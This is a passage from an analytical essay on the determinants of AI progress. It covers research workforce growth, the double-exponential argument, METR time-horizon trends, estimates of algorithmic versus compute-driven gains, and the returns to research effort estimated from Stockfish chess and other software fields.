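A headcount assumes that all researchers are equally productive. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* defends this assumption by noting that real wages in American computing occupations have kept a constant premium over average wages since 1970. If newcomers had been much less capable, the premium would probably have shrunk. This is reasonable evidence for the large and varied group the paper studies, which includes many programmers who do not work on AI, but it is weaker evidence for companies that triple their staff in a year.

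A company that triples its research staff in a year ends the year with two newcomers for every experienced employee. If a newcomer accomplishes half as much as an experienced colleague, the company's effective research labour has only doubled. Part of this shortfall will disappear as the newcomers learn, but some will last if the company hired the best candidates first.

The bias could also run the other way, because high pay now attracts strong mathematicians and physicists who would once have ignored AI, and new recruits can learn from code and courses that didn't exist ten years ago. A headcount can't show which effect is larger. Bloom and colleagues used wages to adjust for skill, but this works badly when pay also reflects a bidding war.

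### Choosing a measure

The number of staff at the leading companies is the best available measure for studying the pace of progress in the most capable models, ideally limited to research and engineering staff and adjusted for skill. Counts of papers and authors are better for the field as a whole, including the universities that train future recruits and produce many of the ideas that companies later use. Submission counts respond fastest to changes in interest, but they are the most exposed to distortion from AI-assisted writing. The growth rates below are averages over different periods, and a short period during a boom will give a higher rate than a long one.

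| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Best suited to asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, long-run trend | Several decades | 7% | 10 years | How has AI research grown over generations? |
| AI papers in OpenAlex | 2013–2024 | 9% | 8 years | How fast is the published field growing? |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2020–2025 | 18% | 4 years | How much interest is there in machine learning research? |
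| AI patents granted | 2010–2024 | 29% | 2.8 years | How actively are companies and institutions claiming inventions? |
| Preprints in four arXiv categories | Up to about 2020 | 44% | 23 months | How quickly did machine learning take off? |
| ICLR submissions | 2024–2026 | About 60% | 1.5 years | How much work do reviewers face? |
| AI projects on GitHub | 2011–2025 | 79% | 14 months | How many people are trying out AI? |
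| Total staff at leading AI companies | 2023–2025 | 100–200% | 8–12 months | How much labour goes into the most capable models? |

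## Does a growing workforce make AI progress double-exponential?

AI capabilities have grown exponentially in terms of effective compute, and so has the number of people working on them. If today's researchers can double software efficiency in a certain time, twice as many might do it faster, and a workforce that keeps doubling might do it faster and faster. Progress would then be double-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially and the doubling time keeps shrinking, whereas under ordinary exponential growth the doubling time stays the same.

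Kurzweil (2001) made the best-known version of this argument, about technology in general, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that each generation of technology provides better tools for building the next, which produces exponential growth. People also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more useful, which adds "a second level of exponential growth." His main evidence came from 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

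Recent versions of the argument mostly count AI systems as the extra researchers. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* starts from an estimate that the number of AI models the world can run grows 25-fold a year. Once those models are as good as people, the population of researchers would in effect grow at that rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Human hiring plays little part in either argument, but the algebra is the same whether L counts people or machines.

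### What the argument assumes about ideas

With compute left out, the growth rate of software efficiency in the idea production function is

g_A = θ A^(φ−1) L^λ

If φ = 1, as in Romer's model, A drops out and only the size of the workforce matters. Let the workforce grow at a constant rate g, so that L is proportional to e^(gt). The growth rate of software efficiency is then g_A(0) e^(λgt), where g_A(0) is its starting value. Because g_A is the rate of change of ln A, integrating gives

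ln A(t) = ln A(0) + [g_A(0)/(λg)] × (e^(λgt) − 1)

The logarithm of A rises exponentially, so A itself grows double-exponentially.

Kurzweil's model is a special case of this equation, with φ = 1, λ = 1 and spending in place of labour. It assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to spending on computers multiplied by the power of each computer, and that this power is proportional to knowledge. The solution printed in the essay contains an error, because its exponent reduces to t², which would make the growth rate rise linearly. But the assumptions do lead to double-exponential growth, as the essay concludes.

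If φ is below 1, the growth rate instead settles at the constant r·g, however fast the workforce grows. If the research population grew 25-fold every year, experiment compute kept up and r were 1.5, software would eventually become 125 times as efficient each year, which is still ordinary exponential growth.

The argument therefore depends on ideas not getting harder to find. It assumes that a fixed staff would have produced the past exponential growth, then adds the effect of hiring. But the staff was already growing during that period. If φ is below 1, growth stayed exponential because of hiring, so the argument counts the effect of hiring twice.

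The economist Barkley Rosser raised much the same objection to Kurzweil in a comment on Econlib (2005). Doubling the rate of innovation might not double productivity growth if research has decreasing returns. Rosser pointed out that patenting had been accelerating for decades while productivity growth had changed little.

The table compares three values of φ. In each case the workforce grows 20% a year, λ is 0.6 and software initially improves by 31% a year. Efficiency is relative to year 0.

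| Year | Pace, φ = 0.6 | Efficiency, φ = 0.6 | Pace, φ = 0.9 | Efficiency, φ = 0.9 | Pace, φ = 1 | Efficiency, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 1.0 | 31% | 1.0 | 31% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.7 | 38% | 1.8 | 41% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 31% | 3.0 | 45% | 3.6 | 53% | 3.9 |
| 6 | 31% | 5.2 | 53% | 8.1 | 69% | 10 |
| 8 | 31% | 8.9 | 63% | 20 | 93% | 33 |
| 10 | 31% | 15 | 73% | 56 | 126% | 143 |

After ten years, software with φ = 1 is more than nine times as efficient as software with φ = 0.6. After two years the difference is only 7%, which would be very hard to detect.

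The case of φ = 0.9 makes the argument hard to test. Progress speeds up throughout the decade because 31% a year is far below the steady state for this value of φ, although its growth rate will eventually level off at a tripling every year. An acceleration lasting several years is therefore compatible with ideas getting harder to find and doesn't by itself show that growth is double-exponential.

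### The long record

Over longer periods, the evidence is mostly against φ = 1. In computer chips, for example, an 18-fold rise in research effort left the pace of improvement almost unchanged.

Kurzweil's own curve also fits the argument less well than it seems to. His fitted formula implies that the growth rate of computing speed per dollar itself rose by 1.2% a year over the twentieth century, or 3.4-fold in total. In the model, that growth rate should rise as fast as spending on computing. Spending surely grew much faster than that over a century that began with mechanical calculators, so each percent of improvement must have taken more and more money.

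The curve has not held up since, either. Extended to 2026, it gives a doubling time of less than eleven months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the price of compute has historically fallen by around 30% a year, so computing power per dollar has doubled about every two years. His figure is for rental prices, which aren't quite what Kurzweil measured, but the gap between the two doubling times is large.

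*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* reports a steady long-run trend in AI papers and patents, and even the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, don't stand out from it. This steadiness is weaker evidence against double-exponential growth than it looks, because twice as many researchers will write about twice as many papers, whatever the value of φ. Performance on machine learning benchmarks is more informative, and it has doubled every two and a half to three years, faster than papers.

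One likely reason is that AI has taken a growing share of the world's computing power. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had revenue equal to 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 and 18% in 2022. The additional chips could therefore have accelerated AI progress even if the number of researchers had never changed.

### Exponential on which scale?

The apparent shape of progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. Its zero point and units are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale, so doubling a score has no particular meaning. Such scores roughly track the logarithm of effective compute, so a straight line on the ECI can correspond to exponential growth in effective compute, and double-exponential growth would appear as an exponential curve.

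METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours instead. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human completion time. The model's 50% time horizon is the completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures task difficulty, and GPT-5 usually finished such tasks much faster than a person would.

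The same benchmark can show linear growth in points and exponential growth in hours. One example is WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) turned its results into an index similar to the ECI and found that a single straight line described them best. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converted WeirdML results into hours, using a language model's estimates of how long the tasks would take a person. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months.

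Measuring progress in hours can even make steady improvement look like acceleration. Suppose a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, and better training lowers that chance from 8% to 6%, 4% and then 2% in successive years. The 50% horizon is ln 2 divided by the failure rate, so it rises from about 9 hours to 12, 17 and 35. It grows by a third in the first year and doubles in the last, although the failure rate falls by two percentage points each year.

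Todd mentions a similar reason why many people expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. A model that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks might also manage tasks of several months. A reader replied that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks often can't lead a large project. If the reader is right, longer tasks will keep requiring new skills and the effect will be weaker. In either case, faster-than-exponential growth in hours would be weak evidence about φ.

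A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it grew.

### Have capabilities accelerated?

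The most careful test so far, Epoch AI's April 2026 study, used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the WeirdML index. A straight line on any of these means a constant pace.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, including one straight line, two separate straight lines, several that bend gently upward, and an exponential, which for time horizons corresponds to double-exponential growth in hours. To compare them, the researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. This penalises curves that match past data closely but forecast badly.

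Three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. The best forecasts on these three came from two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, work through a problem step by step before they answer. Their scores jumped when they arrived and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed one.

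The exponential curve did not rank first, but the study doesn't rule it out. Several of the upward-bending curves also performed well on individual measures, and a few years of data aren't enough to distinguish them reliably.

METR's time horizons have attracted the most attention. In March 2025, METR estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve heading to infinity. Later estimates showed faster growth in recent years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, which used METR's expanded set of tasks, estimated about three and a half months for recent models, which means horizons grew tenfold a year instead of threefold. Poleg's *The Task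 Horizon* gives METR's fitted figures, with data up to April 2026, as about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

The acceleration probably isn't an artefact of how METR timed its human experts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error in the human times would change them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger experts, which might affect the doubling time too.

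One Useful Thing's *The Twilight of the Chatbots* describes METR's measure and two others as rising at "a better than exponential rate". That description fits a doubling time that has shortened, whether it fell once or will keep falling. One forecast that assumed it would keep falling was much too high. *tdko's Shortform* points out that the faster-than-exponential curve in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August, and Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, at about an hour.

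### More researchers or a new method?

We can't infer much about the cause of the acceleration from its size. Suppose research staff at the leading companies doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, in line with the lower estimate for total staff. With φ = 1 and λ = 0.6, software progress would have sped up by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3. This is within the range that Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

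The timing and pattern of the acceleration fit a new method better than a growing workforce. A growing workforce should speed up progress gradually and across most research areas. Epoch AI instead found a jump followed by a steeper line, and the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Computers can check whether answers in these fields are right, which makes it easy to use reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies greatly expanded this kind of training at about the time the trend changed, and they also began letting models use more compute on each answer.

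AI progress has been slower on tasks that a computer can't check. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

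AI progress on work inside the companies may also lag behind the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The shorter horizons are unsurprising because real projects are messier than benchmark tasks, but the slower growth suggests that the benchmark trend overstates how much progress has sped up in general.

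The faster pace could be temporary if a new method caused it. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly because it began as a small part of training compute. Once it takes up a sizable part, they can expand it only about as fast as their total compute. The post therefore predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave time horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend, a lasting gain like that from a one-off expansion of the workforce. METR's November 2026 results show no clear sign of this slowdown.

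Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise attributes part of the recent acceleration to progress becoming easier rather than to greater research effort, and gives reinforcement learning as the example. In the idea production function, this could appear as a rise in θ, which increases the growth rate even if the workforce stays the same.

But people had to invent the new method, and a larger workforce may have found it sooner. Kurzweil allows for this kind of break. He argues that each method follows an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens, and that a new method takes over before progress stalls. On this view, reasoning models are one step in a longer acceleration. For growth to be double-exponential, however, such methods would have to arrive at ever shorter intervals or bring ever larger gains, and a single break in the trend can't show either.

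Newer data will not make the role of human hiring much clearer, because AI tools now speed up research too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the size of this speedup at Anthropic, and Newsroom America reports that it may be about twofold. The period before those tools mattered much is a cleaner test of whether more researchers produce faster growth, but the leading companies had only a few years of rapid hiring in that period, and they were also buying chips as fast as they could.

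## How much of AI progress comes from research and how much from more compute?

To work out how much researchers contributed, analysts first have to separate the gains due to better software from those due to larger training runs. They can estimate a model's training compute from its size and training data, but they can't observe software efficiency directly, so they usually infer it from the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to more workers or more capital.

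Typical estimates attribute roughly half of AI progress to better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending on hardware and 3 for better algorithms. The product is about 11, and algorithms account for 45% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, so the share from algorithms could be from 30% to 53%.

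### How analysts split the gains

Suppose a model's capability score rises steadily with the logarithm of its training compute, T:

score = k ln T + b

The slope k is the effect of extra compute, and b measures the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, someone using last year's methods would need e^(Δb/k) times as much compute to match the new score. That factor is the yearly gain in software efficiency.

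In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 179 models on a scale built like the ECI. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta trained each generation with a single recipe, so differences within it should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. They subtracted the effect of compute from the scores of the most capable models and found that the remainder, b, rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, each year's methods needed about a sixth of the compute that the previous year's needed to reach the same score.

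The best models gained 0.55 points a year in total, so software accounted for a little over half of the gain. Compute would have had to grow about 4.5-fold a year to account for the rest, which is close to its actual growth.

But the result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and software progress of about 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and about 20x. A lower k raises the estimate because it attributes more of the improvement to software and makes each point of improvement equivalent to more compute.

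Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the effects of compute and software progress together from data on 809 models. They converted scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.789. For the same compute and developer, models released around late 2024 scored 0.692 higher than those released in early 2023. Software progress over that period was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, which is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

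The split also depends on which models we compare. Most of the improvement at the frontier came from compute. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of the data. That alone would have added 2.9 to the log-odds, more than the whole improvement of 2.5. Research mattered more for modest models. The compute that major developers needed to score about 15% fell 50-fold, entirely because of better software.

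But GPT-4.5 may be unrepresentative as an end point. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 did worse than they would expect of an OpenAI model with so much compute. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-5 scored 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5, a full year's progress. It did so with less training compute, according to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. With a k of 0.168, the older methods would have needed 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute to match GPT-5. Part of this gain came from letting GPT-5 use more compute on each answer, which the formula leaves out.

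### Why the estimates disagree

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Anson Ho co-wrote. It found that software efficiency roughly tripled each year, a gain of about 22,000-fold over a decade. Estimates have not converged since. When Epoch AI reviewed them in February 2026, their margins of error spanned yearly gains from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

A simple example shows how the range can be so wide. Suppose the best score rises by 10 points a year while training compute quadruples every year. The trend is the same however we divide the 10 points:

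| Points credited to compute | Points credited to software | Implied software progress, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 5 | 4 times |
| 2 | 8 | 256 times |

Models that lie off the trend, such as a small model released late, can help tell these cases apart. But few of them have reliable compute figures, and they may be unusual in other ways too.

Some analysts avoid estimating k by choosing a level of performance and measuring how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. This often leaves them with only a handful of models, which can make the estimate unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a whole year, that would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. The result also depends on the level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer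 vision* (2022), the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, but for 88% accuracy it halved every three weeks.

A different weakness of many statistical models is that they assume all developers have equally good software at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines how this assumption can bias estimates. If developers with better methods also train on more data, the models attribute some of the software gain to the data and understate software progress. If those developers train on less data, the models overstate it. A comparison with experiments that held the methods fixed suggested that the usual estimate of the growth rate might be nine times too high. Software efficiency that seemed to triple every year would then be growing by about 13% a year.

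Other problems push the estimates in both directions. Companies publish little data on the compute they use for reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, so most estimates miss some of the recent gains. Companies may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make software progress look faster than it is. Ho's best guess for software progress in the Epoch AI review is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

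Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from the seven-month doubling time of METR's time horizons, or 3.3-fold growth a year. They estimated that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%, so this growth required effective compute to rise about 14-fold a year. Training compute had grown roughly fourfold a year, so software improvements would account for the remaining factor of about 3.5.

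Experiments give lower figures. In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The gains overlapped, so the newest recipe and dataset together reduced it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues also used small models but extrapolated to larger ones, and estimated a reduction of 2.1-fold a year.

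| Source | Method | Software progress, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical fit | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression on one benchmark | About 3.5 times | – |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5 times | 2–37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 times | 1.8–2.6 |
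| *pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small experiments | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.65 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Pool of four estimates | 2.5 times | 1.5–7.5 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | Judgement | 10 times | 2–50 |

The narrow ranges for the two experiments are misleading because they cover only some sources of error. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, which has driven much recent progress.

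### Gains that depend on scale

If software efficiency really improved 22,000-fold, it should be possible to find the inventions responsible. Gundlach and colleagues looked for them with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it gets. They swapped components of a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, for older versions. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the move to Transformers from LSTMs, the older type of network they replaced, reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total stayed below 100-fold.

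The researchers found most of the missing gain by comparing LSTMs and Transformers at different scales. A Transformer's errors fall faster than an LSTM's as training compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers estimate that at 2023 compute budgets, the switch to Transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold. Developers cut it another 3.7-fold by better balancing network size against the amount of training data, which also matters more in large runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain.

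Some of what looks like research progress is therefore compute growth. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if successive models kept the same design while their compute grew at the historical rate, their efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by 63% a year. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, it wouldn't rise at all. The measured rate of software progress depends on which old method we choose for comparison.

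Developers who train small models have also gained much less from research. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total improvement for models trained with 10^16 operations, a tiny amount today, was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of their figures to calculate that software efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7 if training compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 operations.

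Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which effective compute equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is software quality. Better software helps only while A is smaller than T. If training compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stall even if researchers kept raising A.

It is uncertain how closely actual AI research resembles this case, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two scaling slopes by 25% in either direction would put the total gain anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap with the Transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested for changing slopes and found little sign of them, but its data probably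 included few old designs trained at large scale, where the difference would show.

The benefit of newer improvements may grow or shrink with scale. Forethought cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, cut compute needs 7-fold and 20-fold in large runs, well above the twofold saving that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Careful filtering of training data seems to help small models more, and may do harm when there is enough compute. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

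### What happens if compute growth slows?

Whitfill and colleagues connect progress to compute even more closely. In their model, time horizons depend on effective compute, A × T, and software improves according to the idea production function. Their key assumption is that research effort consists entirely of experiment compute (E = K). Researchers still have to think of the ideas, but adding more researchers doesn't speed up software progress in the model.

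In the steady state, software efficiency then grows at r times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at rate g, effective compute grows at

g + r·g = (1 + r)g

The model also assumes that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of effective compute, as it has roughly been since 2019. If compute growth halves, time horizon growth halves too. Without the assumption about research effort, a company could partly make up for slower chip purchases by hiring more people.

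The assumption about horizons has some support. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, horizons rose with training compute at about the same rate, over roughly four orders of magnitude. The assumption about research effort is more debatable, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, and their test of the two model families can't be used to check it.

In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute grows more slowly after about 2028. In the model, AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would come after the slowdown. If larger training runs also bring diminishing returns, which the data weakly suggest, even a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

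These dates are extrapolated from the old seven-month doubling time. Horizons have grown faster since 2023, so the milestones may well arrive earlier than the model predicts, though a slowdown in compute would still delay them.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes labour, with a weight of about two thirds in research effort and OpenAI's staff growing 60% a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%, which implies that staff growth accounted for only about a tenth of the growth in horizons. Labour contributes so little, despite its large weight, because compute grew much faster than staff and because training compute also raises capabilities directly. But this tenth is the effect of adding researchers, so it is little guide to what would happen without the existing ones.

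### Why past data can't settle the split

Even a perfect measurement of software progress would not show how much of it came from people, because the companies' experiment compute grew along with their staff. With both inputs in the equation, the steady rate of software progress is

g_A = r[γ g_K + (1 − γ) g_L]

where g_K and g_L are the growth rates of experiment compute and staff, and γ is the weight of compute. Suppose both inputs double every year and software efficiency triples. Then r must be about 1.6, but γ could have any value. If γ is 0.2, doubling the staff every year without adding any compute would eventually improve software 2.4-fold a year. If γ is 0.8, it would improve software by only 25% a year. Both values fit the past equally well.

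Different growth rates for the two inputs would help only a little, because as long as both grow steadily, the data provide one equation for two unknowns, r and γ. Year-to-year changes could in principle provide more information, but companies tend to hire and buy chips at the same times, when they have raised money or expect AI to become more profitable.

Sometimes there is no correct way to divide progress between research and compute, and any rule for doing so is a convention. For example, the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs rose from about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets to at least 352-fold at 2023 budgets. That increase depended on both the invention of the Transformer and the extra compute, without which the advantage would have stayed at about 77-fold.

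The usual accounting also credits compute with some gains that researchers made possible. Very large training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and *pretraining progress is mostly data* points out that much of the work on model design went into preventing this. Such work may save little compute in a small experiment, but a company could not use its additional chips without it. Cheaper hardware also comes from research, though mostly by chip designers outside the AI research workforce.

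To measure researchers' contribution separately from that of compute, we would need cases where staff and compute did not grow together, such as teams of similar size and skill with very different compute budgets.

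## How much software progress does extra research effort buy?

If the returns to research effort, r, are 0.8, software efficiency eventually rises 1.7-fold each time research effort doubles. If r is 2, it rises fourfold. Most central estimates for AI software fall between these two values, but their margins of error are wide and the data behind them are poor. Researchers care most about whether r is above 1, because progress could then accelerate by itself if AI systems did all the research. In a field that relies on hiring people, progress doesn't change abruptly at that threshold, and an r of 0.9 yields nearly as much progress as an r of 1.1.

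### How to estimate r

An estimate needs two series, one for software efficiency and one for research effort. Dividing the average growth rate of the first by that of the second gives r directly, but only if the field is in its steady state. To avoid that assumption, analysts can fit the idea production function itself. Dividing it by A and taking logarithms gives

ln g_A = ln θ − (1−φ) ln A + λ ln E

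This has the form of a linear regression. The coefficient on ln A measures how much harder percentage gains become as software improves, holding effort fixed. The coefficient on ln E measures how much faster progress is with more effort, holding software fixed. Dividing λ by 1 − φ gives r.

The regression can't reliably separate λ from φ when effort and efficiency rise together at steady rates. Suppose effort grew 20% a year for decades and software efficiency grew 31% a year. The values λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.6 fit this history perfectly, but so do λ = 1 and φ = 1/3, since both pairs give r = 1.5. To tell them apart, analysts need a period in which effort stalled or surged. Erdil and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bloom and colleagues' data on the whole US economy. The correlation between research input and productivity is 0.974, so 67 years of data provide about as much information about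 the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

Software also comes out in versions at irregular intervals, so there is no growth rate to observe at each moment. Erdil and colleagues therefore solve the equation for the progress between two dates:

A₂^(1−φ) − A₁^(1−φ) = (1−φ) θ ∫ E^λ dt

The left side measures the progress from one version to the next, and the integral adds up the research effort in between. The model also includes random variation, with occasional large jumps, to allow for luck. The estimates of θ, φ and λ are the values that make the actual history most probable.

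### Chess has the best data

This method needs many observations, and computer chess is the only software field Erdil and colleagues study that has enough. Stockfish is one of the strongest chess programs, and its code and test records are public. Its developers estimate how many Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, each new version gains, and they know how many the program gains from extra thinking time. The researchers combine the two, so that a gain of about 99 Elo points counts as a doubling of software efficiency. They measure research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a shared platform where developers try out proposed changes.

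The estimated r for chess is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* converts this into a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12, so the true value is probably just below the threshold of 1 but could be above it.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23% a year) gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate of 0.83. With an r of 0.83, the same growth in testing would sustain progress of only about 19% a year. Dividing this way counts the rest as a result of the growth in testing, but it can come from lucky jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to judge positions with a small neural network, and from a field that has not yet settled into its steady state.

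The chess data also provide evidence that measured effort affects progress at all, which many datasets fail to do. Erdil and colleagues compared their model with one in which λ = 0, so that more testing makes no difference. If testing made no difference, a result this strong would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. When they fitted both models to the first 80% of the data, the one with testing also predicted the rest slightly better. The same comparison for the US economy was not statistically significant by the usual standard, so the data alone give only weak evidence that the growing number of American researchers raised productivity, though there may be other good reasons to believe it.

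Even for chess, promising ideas could explain part of the link between testing and progress, since developers may test more when they have them. The chess data also measure effort differently from the AI research data, by counting tests. Each test takes computer time, so the count depends on both the developers' ideas and the compute available to try them. This makes it a better measure of total effort than a headcount, but it doesn't show what extra developers would achieve without extra compute.

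Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate more weight than those for other fields because the chess data are much better. Those data are of limited use, however, if language models improve differently. A chess program does one narrow task, and its developers can measure small improvements by having two versions play each other many times.

### Other kinds of software

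For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured progress in computer vision by the fall in compute needed to train a model to a given accuracy, and in reinforcement learning by the fall in practice that programs needed to learn Atari games. The other two fields, SAT solvers and linear programming, are older. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan within given limits. To measure research effort, they used OpenAlex to count how many people had written relevant papers.

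One growth rate isn't enough to determine three unknowns. The estimate therefore uses Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The starting range for r had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5.

| Field and period | Efficiency doubled every | r by simple division | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
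| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
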